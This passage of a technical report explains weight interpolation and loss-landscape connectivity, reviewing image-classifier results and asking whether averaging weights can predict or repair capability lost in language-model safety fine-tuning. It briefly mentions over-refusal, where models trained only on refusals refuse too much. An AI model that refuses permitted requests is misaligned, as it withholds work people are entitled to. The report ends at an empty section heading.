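# Weight interpolation and capability loss from safety fine-tuning

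## What are safety fine-tuning, capability loss and weight interpolation?

Safety fine-tuning is further training that makes a language model refuse or avoid harmful outputs, such as instructions for building a weapon. It changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model computes. The model also relies on these weights to do mathematics, write code and translate, so training it to refuse can weaken some of those abilities. Weight interpolation creates a new model by averaging, number by number, the weights from before and after a training run. It drew attention through work on image classifiers, where averaging restored much of the robustness lost during fine-tuning.

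That finding might help a developer forecast how much ability a language model will lose in safety training, or it might explain why the model loses it. Even if it does neither, it might offer a way to restore the ability with little compute. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

### From base model to chat model

A language model is first pre-trained on a very large amount of text. It predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or refuse to answer them.

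*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes the classic fine-tuning recipe. Contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained its base model GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to score the preferred outputs higher. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts while a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted its weights to raise the reward model's score. Training on human rankings this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

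*Tulu 3* (2024), a detailed account of an open post-training recipe, gives the usual objective. Training maximises

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and the KL term measures how far the model's output probabilities π have drifted from those of the reference model, π_ref, with which this stage began. The constant β sets the price of drifting. So RLHF already has a leash on it, but the leash holds the model's outputs and leaves the weights free to move.

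Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. It takes pairs of answers, one preferred (y_c) and one rejected (y_r), and maximises

log σ( β log[π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words, the preferred answer should gain more probability, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one does. The model need not generate any answers during training, which makes DPO cheaper to run.

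Safety data can enter at any of these stages, usually as a small share of a large mixture. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every dataset behind *Olmo 3*, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The SFT mixture for their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model has about 2.27 million prompts, of which roughly 90,000 (4%) come from three safety collections. A typical safety example pairs a harmful request with a refusal. Some collections add innocent requests that look harmful, because a model trained only on refusals starts refusing too much.

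Developers can also train for safety during pre-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on data that included about 1% synthetic documents describing AI systems that behave well. Before any post-training, the rate at which the models chose the misaligned action in test scenarios fell from 45% to 9%. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied identical SFT and DPO to models that differed only in the last stretch of pre-training. The branch with safety data lost a little capability, and nearly all of that loss was present before DPO began. A base model is therefore not always a clean "before safety" baseline, which complicates the definitions below.

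### Alignment tax and safety tax

In its older, broader sense, an alignment tax is anything extra that developers spend or lose by making a system aligned. LessWrong's *alignment tax* entry includes developer time, computing power and lost performance. The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the tax into lost performance, development effort and delay before deployment. Only lost performance is relevant to weight interpolation. Ouyang and colleagues used the term in that sense to describe how their training made the model worse than GPT-3 on some reading-comprehension and translation tests.

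To measure the loss one has to pick a starting point, and papers pick different ones. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts the score after safety post-training from the score of the *pre-trained* model. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, start later. They write J(θ) for a model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks, θ0 for the weights just before safety alignment and θ for the weights after it, and define the safety tax as

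T = max( J(θ0) − J(θ), 0 ).

A model that improves pays a tax of zero.

The choice of baseline can change whether safety fine-tuning appears to improve or reduce capability. Suppose a base model scores 60 on a reasoning test, instruction tuning raises the score to 66, and safety fine-tuning then lowers it to 62. The final model scores two points higher than the base model but four points lower than the model just before safety fine-tuning, so only the second comparison shows a capability loss. If instruction tuning had lowered the score instead, a comparison with the base model would wrongly attribute that loss to safety fine-tuning.

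The two interpolation papers below measure an alignment tax, but neither isolates the safety tax, meaning the part of the loss that safety fine-tuning alone causes. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) compare publicly released base models with their released chat versions, so the gap they measure includes the effects of all post-training. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) start from a model they have already instruction-tuned and measure only the effect of RLHF, but their RLHF data rewards helpfulness as well as harmlessness.

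Measuring the capability lost to safety fine-tuning requires two models that differ only in their safety data. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Safety Tax* brought that term into use for reasoning models, tested finished models before and after training them on only 1,000 safety examples, and found that reasoning accuracy fell. *Tulu 3* reports a similar comparison, in which the same SFT mixture was run with and without its safety data, and most other skills stayed about the same. The first design measures the loss from adding safety training at the end, while the second measures the loss from including safety data in a large mixture from the start.

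Even the before-and-after comparison measures the effect of training on particular safety data rather than the effect of becoming safer. One of Huang and colleagues' two datasets attaches a short, fixed train of thought to every refusal, and a model might lose accuracy simply because it learns to reason briefly. A control run on equally short answers to harmless questions would help separate the effect of brevity from the effect of learning to refuse.

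Researchers use the terms "safety tax" and "alignment tax" loosely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) treats them as the same thing, and Tice and colleagues apply "safety tax" to a capability loss that arises in pre-training. To interpret a figure reported under either name, readers need to know which two models were compared.

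### Averaging two sets of weights

Let θ0 be the weights before a fine-tuning run and θ1 the weights after it. The interpolated model is

θ(α) = (1−α)θ0 + αθ1.

In this report, α=0 is the model before fine-tuning and α=1 is the model after it, whatever letter a given paper uses. Suppose a model has two weights, which are (2, −1) before fine-tuning and (4, 3) after. Interpolation gives (3, 1) at α=0.5 and (2.5, 0) at α=0.25, which is closer to the original. A real model has billions of weights, but the arithmetic is the same and requires no further training. It does require access to both sets of weights, so people who can reach a model only through a company's interface can't do it.

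The difference θ1 − θ0, here (2, 4), is the task vector of the run. Interpolation adds a fraction α of the task vector to the original weights.

Averaging two models' weights can give a different result from averaging their answers. Suppose the two-weight model multiplies its input by both weights in turn. For an input of 1, the original model outputs 2 × −1 = −2 and the fine-tuned model outputs 4 × 3 = 12, so the average of their answers is 5. The averaged model outputs 3 × 1 = 3. A deep network has many layers of such multiplications with non-linear steps between them, and the formula does not guarantee that the averaged model will work at all.

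The model at α=0 also varies between papers. Hu and colleagues use the base model, so averaging mixes back in weights that have had no safety post-training, while Lin and colleagues use a model that already follows instructions. Hu and colleagues' main results also use spherical interpolation, which follows an arc instead of a straight line, with linear interpolation as a check.

Some fine-tuning runs restrict the task vector from the start. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) represents the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, which limits the change to a few directions. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 LoRA update has about 65,000 adjustable numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

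### Scoring the result

An averaged model has at least two scores that matter, and one may improve while another gets worse. Researchers usually compare such models using the Pareto front, the set of models for which no other available model is better on one measure without being worse on another. If model A scores 70 on reasoning and 80 on safety while model B scores 65 and 75, B is off the front because A is better on both. A model that scores 60 and 90 stays on the front because its safety score is the highest. The choice of measures is important. Lin and colleagues plot reward against performance on language tasks, while Hu and colleagues plot accuracy or instruction-following against calibration error.

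Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model that gives its answers 90% confidence and gets 60% of them right has a gap of 0.3. The common version sorts answers into bins by confidence, then averages the gaps across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. A model can keep its accuracy through post-training and still become badly overconfident, which is a loss that accuracy doesn't measure.

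"Robustness" needs the most careful definition because the image-model finding depends on it. In that finding, it means accuracy under distribution shift, so a robust classifier fine-tuned on photographs should still recognise the same objects in sketches. In writing on AI safety, the word more often means resistance to misuse, such as refusing a harmful request even when a user disguises it. Wang and colleagues use it to mean resistance to input noise that an attacker has designed to cause wrong answers. Better accuracy under distribution shift is not evidence of better resistance to misuse. Improving the former could even weaken the latter, because moving back towards the original weights may also make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

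### Prediction, explanation and repair

**Prediction** means using interpolation results to forecast the size or kind of capability loss in a new model before that loss can be measured. A curve of capability against α does not predict the loss in the model it was drawn from, because drawing it requires θ1, and anyone who has θ1 can measure the loss directly. Curves from earlier models, or from image classifiers, would count as prediction if a developer could use them to forecast the next language model's loss more accurately than by assuming it will lose about as much as the last one.

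Such a test must also hold safety fixed, since a run that barely changes a model's refusals will probably show little capability loss. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes measuring the capability lost when each model reaches the same safety target, under a preregistered protocol, which fixes the analysis before the results are known. Canale also proves that extrapolating from small models can be misleading. Suppose the capability loss is a sum of two terms that grow with model size N, say N^0.5 + 0.01·N^1.5. At N=1 the first term dominates and the loss grows roughly as N^0.5. At N=100 the terms are equal and the local exponent is 1; at N=10,000 it is about 1.5. A fit to only the small models would badly underestimate the loss in large ones. Canale's own preregistered measurements cover the training effort that safety requires, not the capability lost, so they can serve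 as a template for this test but don't provide its result.

**Explanation** means that capability loss comes from moving away from the original weights. Fine-tuning changes only the weights, so this is trivially true unless it means that the *amount* of movement determines the loss. In that case, among runs that reach the same level of safety, those that end nearer the original weights should lose less, and runs that move equally far on different data should lose about equally. In a rival account, Sun and colleagues show that, for a small enough training step, the loss in reasoning depends on whether the safety update points against the direction that improves reasoning. Steps of equal length can therefore cause a large loss or none. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instead attributes the loss to a mismatch between the safety data,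 which other models or people usually write, and the text the model would produce itself.

**Repair** means that averaging produces a single model that regains capability and keeps its safety. Suppose fine-tuning takes a model from 60 to 50 on reasoning and from 40 to 95 on safety. An average that scores 58 on reasoning and 93 on safety is a repair, but one that scores 58 and 60 is not, because it has lost most of the safety gain. Averaging must also beat alternatives such as stopping the training early or, as Ouyang and colleagues did, mixing pre-training text into RLHF.

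Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning can restore lost reasoning ability even when the distance the weights moved didn't cause the loss. In another two-weight model, the first weight controls how long the model reasons and the second controls how readily it refuses. The model reasons well if the first weight is at least 7 and refuses harmful requests if the second is at least 3. It starts at (10, 0), and fine-tuning on refusals with clipped reasoning moves it to (4, 6), where it is safe but reasons poorly. The halfway average is (7, 3), which meets both thresholds. But a run that ended at (10, 8.5) would have moved the weights just as far, about 8.5 units, without any loss of reasoning, so the damage came from the clipped reasoning in the data rather than the distance.

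Something like this may happen in real models. The distribution-grounded paper rewrote Huang and colleagues' terse refusal data to resemble the target model's own output. Without any weight averaging, average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning on the original data. We would still need to know whether the weights moved as far in both runs before counting this result against the distance account.

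## What did interpolation recover in image classifiers?

The first evidence that weight averaging can repair a fine-tuned model came from image classifiers. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) took a model that recognised objects in many kinds of picture and fine-tuned it on one kind. It became worse at several of the others. Averaging its weights with the original weights restored the lost accuracy and kept the gains from fine-tuning. They called the method WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning).

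### The CLIP experiment

Their main model was CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on about 400 million images with captions. CLIP contains two networks, an encoder g that turns an image into a list of numbers and an encoder h that does the same for text. Training made the two lists similar for an image and its own caption, and dissimilar for mismatched pairs. The result works as a classifier straight away. For each class one writes a caption s_j, such as "a photo of a lemon", and the predicted class for an image x is the one with the most similar caption:

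argmax_j ⟨g(x), h(s_j)⟩.

Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because the model has seen no labelled examples from the task.

The caption vectors h(s_j) can serve as the final layer of an ordinary classifier, so training can continue from there. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder and the final layer together on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then tested the model on ImageNet and on five collections that share its classes, or some of them, but contain different pictures. ImageNet-V2 is a fresh reproduction of the ImageNet test set. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, ImageNet Sketch contains sketches, and ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that an older network had misclassified. Accuracy, in per cent, came out as follows:

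| Test set | Zero-shot (α=0) | Fine-tuned (α=1) | Averaged (α=0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.6 points but lowered average accuracy on the shifted sets by 4.8 points. Accuracy rose on ImageNet-V2, the set most like the training data, and fell most on ImageNet-A, by more than 12 points. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights equally gave a model that beat both on every set in the table. This model more than recovered the lost accuracy, averaging 3.5 points above the original on the shifted sets.

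Most mixtures of the two models were usable. At α=0.8, a fifth of the way back to the original weights, the shifted average had already returned to the zero-shot level, and ImageNet accuracy was 86.9%. The shifted average peaked at 77.4% near α=0.35, and ImageNet accuracy peaked at 87.1% between about 0.6 and 0.7. Values of α in the middle of the range came close to both peaks.

Raw accuracy understates the damage that fine-tuning did. Among models trained only on ImageNet, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also do better on the shifted sets, in a regular enough way that one predicts the other. A model that gains ten points on ImageNet ought to gain under shift too. Wortsman and colleagues therefore used *effective robustness*, a measure that Taori and colleagues had introduced:

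ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − β(Acc_ref(f)).

Here Acc_ref is model f's accuracy on the reference data (ImageNet), Acc_shift is its accuracy on a shifted set, and β gives the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same reference accuracy. Suppose ordinary models that score 76% on ImageNet score 50% on the shifted set, and those that score 86% score 62%. If a model's ImageNet accuracy rises from 76% to 86% while its shifted accuracy falls from 73% to 69%, it loses four points of shifted accuracy but 16 points of effective robustness, which drops from 23 to 7.

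### What the target accuracy does not reveal

A developer who measured only ImageNet accuracy would have missed the loss of accuracy under distribution shift. Wortsman and colleagues trained a smaller CLIP model for ten epochs (passes through the data) at two learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights), 3·10⁻⁵ and 3·10⁻⁶. The two runs differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points under shift. Choosing the learning rate by ImageNet accuracy could even increase the loss, because going from 10⁻⁷ to 3·10⁻⁵ raised ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but lowered accuracy under shift by 8.

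Averaging gave a better trade-off between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under distribution shift than any of the gentler training methods Wortsman and colleagues tried. These were lower learning rates, fewer epochs, early stopping, and a penalty λ‖θ − θ0‖² added to the training objective. The penalty grows as the weights θ move away from their original values θ0.

The penalty failed even though, like averaging, it keeps the model near its starting point. If nearness alone protected robustness, the two methods should have performed about equally well, so robustness evidently depends on where the weights end up as well as how far they move.

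Only one alternative reached the same frontier, and it too averages weights. An exponential moving average keeps a running mean μ of the weights during training, updating it at every step t by

μ_t = βμ_(t−1) + (1−β)θ_t,

where β, now a decay constant, controls how slowly the mean changes. If the mean starts at θ0, then after T steps it still contains the original weights with a share of β^T. It is exactly an interpolation with α = 1 − β^T between the original weights and an average over the training run.

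Interpolation also helped models other than CLIP, though α=0.5 was not always the best choice. For BASIC-L, fine-tuning lowered average accuracy under distribution shift from 84.1% to 76.3%, and α=0.5 brought it back to 83.4%. For a large vision transformer pre-trained on JFT, a Google image collection, α=0.5 raised the average under shift by 2.3 points but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.5 points. With α=0.8, the same model still gained 2.2 points under shift, and its ImageNet accuracy stayed within 0.2 points. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α=0.5 when nothing is known about the application, and leave open how to choose α for a particular one.

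All of this concerns image classification. They expected the finding to carry over to language but did not test it.

### Why the average beat both models

Wortsman and colleagues could explain the gain best in a simplified case, where fine-tuning changes only the final layer W and leaves the encoder alone. The output is then linear in the weights that changed, so averaging weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores:

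g(x)ᵀ[(1−α)W0 + αW1] = (1−α)·g(x)ᵀW0 + α·g(x)ᵀW1.

Averaging two models' scores helps if they make different mistakes and each is more confident where it is right. The zero-shot and fine-tuned classifiers met both conditions. They often disagreed on images that one of them got right, and the gap between the highest and second-highest score was larger for the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and for the zero-shot model under distribution shift.

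Given a sketch of a lemon, the zero-shot model might score "lemon" 9 and "orange" 4, while the fine-tuned model scores them 5 and 6. The averages are 7 and 5, which gives the correct answer, "lemon". On an ordinary photograph, the fine-tuned model would have the wider gap between its scores, so the average would usually match its answer. In the experiment, when the two models disagreed and the average matched one of them, it matched the zero-shot model more often on every ImageNet-derived shift except ImageNet-V2.

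That argument does not cover the main result, in which fine-tuning changed every layer. The equation above then fails, and Wortsman and colleagues instead report a regularity. On ImageNet and all five shifted sets, the averaged model was at least as accurate as the weighted mean of its parents' accuracies:

Acc(θ(α)) ≥ (1−α)·Acc(θ0) + α·Acc(θ1).

Tossing a biased coin to decide which model answers gives, on average, a weighted average of the two models' accuracies. A fair coin would give 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% under distribution shift, well below the 86.8% and 76.9% achieved by averaging the models' weights. The paper relates this gain to linear mode connectivity, the tendency of some pairs of networks to have low loss all along the line between their weights, but describes the exact shape of the loss landscape as an open problem.

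### How fine-tuning distorts features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) proposes a mechanism for the harm done by fine-tuning, which the results above don't explain. Training every layer often gives higher accuracy on the target data than training the final layer alone, but lower accuracy under distribution shift. The paper attributes this lower accuracy to the effects of placing a new, badly fitted final layer on top of good pre-trained features.

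A toy network illustrates the steps. Each image has two properties, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is x₁ + x₂. The network computes a feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ and multiplies it by a final weight v. Pre-training has learned good features, b₁ = b₂ = 1, so v should be 1, but the final layer is new and v starts at 2. Every training image has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

At the start the network outputs 2 where it should output 1. Gradient descent reduces this error by lowering both v and b₁. It doesn't change b₂, because x₂ is zero in every training image and so b₂ has no effect on the error. Training stops when v·b₁ = 1, which for very small steps happens at v ≈ 1.82 and b₁ ≈ 0.55. The network's output is then correct on the training images. But the two features are no longer consistent with each other as they were before fine-tuning, because v has adapted to the smaller b₁ while b₂ is unchanged. For an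 image with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the network therefore outputs 1.82 instead of 1.

Kumar and colleagues proposed a remedy called LP-FT, which first trains only the final layer (linear probing) and then fine-tunes the whole network. In the toy case, the first stage moves v to 1. This brings the error to zero, so the second stage doesn't change the features, and the model also gives the right answer for the shifted image. In a real network, some error remains after the first stage, so LP-FT reduces the distortion but doesn't eliminate it.

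When Wortsman and colleagues trained only CLIP's final layer, ImageNet accuracy reached 85.2% and average accuracy under distribution shift fell from 73.4% to 72.6%. Training the encoder as well raised ImageNet accuracy by one more point but lowered the shifted average by another four. Most of the loss under shift therefore came with changes to the features, as the mechanism implies. A bad starting layer is a less convincing explanation, because their final layer began as CLIP's own working zero-shot classifier.

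Averaging also helped when only the final layer was retrained, which left the features fixed. With α=0.5, that model's average accuracy under distribution shift rose from 72.6% to 75.9%, above CLIP's accuracy before fine-tuning. Feature distortion cannot have caused the loss that averaging repaired here, so repairing a loss by averaging is weak evidence for any particular explanation of it.

### Many runs, one curve

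Among the vision papers, *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to predicting the trade-off. An appendix plots interpolation curves from the original CLIP model to many versions fine-tuned with different settings. When data augmentation (the random cropping and altering of training images) was held fixed, the curves often nearly coincided, so a developer who had drawn one could guess much of the trade-off for the next run.

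Such a guess would have narrow scope, because the runs shared a pre-trained model and a dataset, and changing the augmentation could change the curve. To forecast a loss, a developer would also need to know where on the curve a new run will land, which the curve alone doesn't show.

Averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models, which produces a "soup", gave results beyond the curves of all the individual runs. The study's main recipe, the greedy soup, adds models one at a time and keeps each only if accuracy on held-out data does not fall. It selected five of 72 fine-tuned models, and their average scored 81.0% on ImageNet and 50.8% under distribution shift, compared with 80.4% and 47.8% for the best single model. Soups of models fine-tuned at very high learning rates could fail because accuracy collapsed between the models' weights. Averaging weights also did little to improve calibration,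 unlike averaging the models' outputs, so a more accurate soup may not give better confidence estimates.

### Harder tests

Later studies have found settings where fine-tuning does far more damage and averaging repairs less of it. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on one of eight shifted versions of ImageNet, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this for each of the eight. In the most striking case, a model pre-trained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned images, began with an average accuracy of 61.5% on the eight sets and lost 38.1 points. A model pre-trained only on the much smaller ImageNet gained 1.3 points under the same procedure.

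Interpolation reduced the 38.1-point loss to 21.6 points, recovering less than half of it. LP-FT reduced the loss only to 37.1 points. This is a hard test of LP-FT, though, because the models had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet and had a well-fitted final layer.

The size of the collapse depended heavily on how the model was fine-tuned. Switching to the AdamW optimiser with a low learning rate cut the same model's loss from 38.1 points to 4.8. Small fine-tuning sets made the collapse worse, and it appeared in CLIP models and their descendants but in none of the conventionally supervised models. A large pre-training set therefore doesn't guarantee robustness after fine-tuning, but careful fine-tuning can avoid most of the collapse.

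Interpolation made a few models less robust than ordinary fine-tuning did. Hwang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP models directly from their zero-shot classifiers, and this happened with all three that used ResNet-50, an older architecture. The version trained on OpenAI's data lost 24.1 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 29.1 after interpolation.

In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) instead used interpolation to test whether a loss is reversible. They fine-tuned a CLIP-type model to match photographs of 200 bird classes with their names, then tested it on 348 other bird classes. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on these other classes from 82.9% to 71.6%. Interpolating at α=0.5 brought it back to 82.3%, while accuracy on the 200 training classes was 91.5%, slightly above the fine-tuned model's 91.1%.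 This was one run of one model on one training set, so the precise figures deserve little weight.

Calling the loss "reversible" could also mislead, because half of the averaged model is the original, which could already name the held-out birds. The averaged model's success shows that one set of weights can hold both the old ability and the new one, but not that the fine-tuned model still held the old ability in some hidden form.

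A separate test by Onda and colleagues measured the image features more directly. In two other models from the study, they assigned each photograph to the class whose other photographs it most resembled, without using any text. Accuracy on the held-out birds was about 91% before fine-tuning and 88% after it. The image features still contained most of what distinguishes one bird from another, and much of the failure seems to have been in connecting those features to names.

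Object detectors must draw a box around each object as well as name it. In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four detector architectures on narrow sets of objects and counted how many objects outside those sets the detectors still boxed. This coverage fell by 5 to 63 points under their stricter criterion for a matching box, even as accuracy on the new task rose. They then mixed a quarter of the original model back in (α=0.75 in this report's notation) on three architectures and two datasets. Coverage rose in all six combinations, and accuracy on the new task fell by at most 2.5 points.

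The accuracy lost by interpolating further toward the original weights varied a great deal. With the Faster R-CNN detector, coverage recovered substantially on a dataset of tabletop objects with almost no loss of accuracy, but on the second dataset accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the coverage recovered. Bui and colleagues conjecture that the shape of the curve reflects how far fine-tuning moved the weights, but none of their experiments isolates that cause. With another detector, YOLOX, the score on the new task for the tabletop data fell from 80.0 at α=0.75 to 66.6 at α=0.5 and 24.2 at α=0.25, so the halfway point that worked well for CLIP would have been a poor choice here.

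The results also depend on which values are averaged. Besides the weights that training adjusts, many vision networks store running statistics that they use to rescale their internal signals. In YOLOX, interpolating these statistics accounted for between a third and just over half of the recovered coverage. ResNet-50 models also store such statistics, which may be related to their poor results, but nobody has tested this.

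### What the result depends on

The strongest results come from a setting with three features that seem to help averaging. No study here varied them one at a time, so we can only infer their importance from where averaging worked well and where it worked less well.

The original and fine-tuned CLIP models choose from the same list of class names, and the correct answer for any given picture is the same for both. Averaging therefore combines two imperfect solutions to the same task. In the detectors, the class list changed, so the part of the network that names objects came entirely from the fine-tuned model. At low α, that part received features mostly from the original model, which is probably one reason accuracy on the new task collapsed. Safety fine-tuning differs even more from the CLIP case because it deliberately changes the desired behavior from complying with harmful requests to refusing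 them.

CLIP also scored 76.6% on ImageNet before any fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues note that interpolating with the pre-trained model is possible only because that model can already classify images. It is less clear how good the model must be. On two further datasets, one of satellite images and one of wildlife photographs, the zero-shot model scored below 30%, yet averaging it with the fine-tuned model still gave better results under shift than fine-tuning alone. Scores rose from 46.0% to 49.5% on one dataset and from 39.9 to 46.1, on a different measure, on the other. A language model with no safety training may be excellent at mathematics but have almost no tendency to refuse, so it already has the ability one wants to recover but lacks the behaviour one wants to keep.

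Finally, a classifier picks one answer from a fixed list, so averaging can change every score without causing an error, as long as the correct class still scores highest. A language model working through a proof picks hundreds of tokens in a row, each from tens of thousands of options and each conditional on the ones before, so a small change early on can make the rest of the answer wrong.

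## Why can the weights of two networks be averaged at all?

Averaging the weights of two good networks usually produces a useless one. WiSE-FT avoided this because one of its two networks was a fine-tuned copy of the other. Shared history like this makes averaging possible, but it does not show how much capability an average recovers or what happens to abilities nobody measured.

### The loss barrier

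Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how badly a network does on some data. To find out whether two networks average well, researchers evaluate the loss at many points on the straight line between their weights and look for a hump. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured the hump as its highest point minus the mean of the two ends. For a loss L, this gives the loss barrier:

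B = max_α L((1−α)θ0 + αθ1) − ½[L(θ0) + L(θ1)].

Frankle and colleagues applied the same formula to error rates. If two classifiers each get 8% of images wrong and the worst average of their weights gets 60% wrong, the barrier is 52 points. They tried 30 evenly spaced values of α and ignored barriers below two points. Two networks are *linearly mode connected* when the barrier between them is about zero. A "mode" is a set of weights with low loss.

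The formula suits two networks that are about equally good, and *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) defines it only for that case. A language model before and after safety fine-tuning does not fit that case. Suppose its loss on a refusal test falls in a straight line from 3 at α=0 to 1 at α=1. The highest loss is 3 and the mean of the two ends is 2, so the formula gives a barrier of 1 even though there is no hump. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) uses a version that gives zero for a straight line. It subtracts the weighted mean of the ends, (1−α)L(θ0) + αL(θ1), from the loss at each α and takes the largest difference.

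Even a zero barrier only means that averaging does no harm. If capability and safety both changed linearly between the two networks, moving the fine-tuned weights a tenth of the way back to the original weights would recover a tenth of the lost capability and give up a tenth of the safety gain. For averaging to improve on that trade-off, the loss between the two networks has to fall below the straight line connecting its values at each end.

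### Why separately trained networks clash

The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, and two training runs generally produce different orders. For example, suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by its own weight and replaces a negative result with zero, and the network adds the two results. With weights (1, −1), the first unit outputs x when x is positive and the second outputs −x when x is negative, so the network outputs |x|. Swapping the weights to (−1, 1) reverses the order of the units, and the network still outputs |x|. Averaging the two sets of weights gives (0, 0), and a network with those weights outputs 0 for every input.

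Swapping the second network's units before averaging would solve the problem by making the two sets of weights identical. In a larger network, reordering a layer's units leaves the output unchanged if the next layer's incoming weights are reordered to match. Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10^3498 such reorderings for a network with three layers of 512 units, and 10^55109 for ResNet-50.

Entezari and colleagues had conjectured that, for most networks that ordinary training finds, some reordering of the units removes the barrier. Ainsworth and colleagues looked for these reorderings. Their fastest method uses no data and permutes one network's units to make its weights as similar as possible to the other's. It takes one layer at a time, finds the best pairing of units while holding the other layers fixed, and repeats until nothing improves. With such methods, they were the first to remove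 the barrier between two independently trained ResNets, on a set of small images in ten classes. On ImageNet, the much larger collection used in the CLIP experiments, reordering lowered the barrier but did not remove it.

They also constructed low-loss networks that no reordering can connect. Ordinary training does not seem to reach such solutions, and nobody has fully explained why. Connectivity therefore depends on which solutions training tends to find. The architecture alone does not guarantee it, and a new kind of training could in principle find solutions that cannot be connected this way.

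### What a shared start changes

Two networks that start from the same random weights can still train to weights that cannot be usefully averaged. Frankle and colleagues copied an untrained network and trained both copies on the same images, but with different random ordering and augmentation. For all but the smallest network, error rose to the level of random guessing when they interpolated between the two copies' trained weights. The early steps of training are evidently enough to cause this incompatibility.

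The result changed when Frankle and colleagues trained the network for a while before copying it. For a small ResNet, 3% of the training run was enough to remove the barrier between the finished copies. ResNet-50 on ImageNet needed 20%. To check whether this was only because later copies had less time to drift apart, they reran the experiment on two of the networks, giving the copies a full-length training run after the split. The barriers were indistinguishable from before, so the effect came from the state of the network at the split.

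Fine-tuning starts from the end of a training run, far beyond that point. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) took image classifiers pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on new tasks, including chest X-rays and quick hand drawings. Pairs of networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights had no barrier between them, and some averages did slightly better than either network in the pair. Pairs trained from random weights had clear barriers, even when both networks started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned networks also stayed much closer together in weight space. On ordinary photographs, two of them ended 193 units apart, compared with 815 for two networks trained from scratch. A fine-tuned network ended about 165 units from its pre-trained weights.

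This explains why weights can be averaged after fine-tuning. The units keep their order and roughly their functions, so averaging two weights combines two versions of the same thing. However, both studies interpolated between sibling networks trained for the same goal. Repairing a safety-trained model means interpolating between a model and its own fine-tuned copy, which were trained for different goals. Their shared start keeps their units in matching order but guarantees little else.

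Much of the literature on "connected" networks concerns curved low-loss paths, which don help someone who wants to average two checkpoints in one step, because the average lies on the straight line between them. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, built low-loss paths between independently trained image generators, and between independently trained models that match images with text, by moving a few layers at a time and retraining after each move. They distinguish these paths from straight ones, which researchers usually find only between networks that share their early training or whose symmetries have been aligned. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, also found low-loss paths between separately trained GPT-2 language models, but plain averaging ran into a substantial barrier.

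### Aligning billion-parameter transformers

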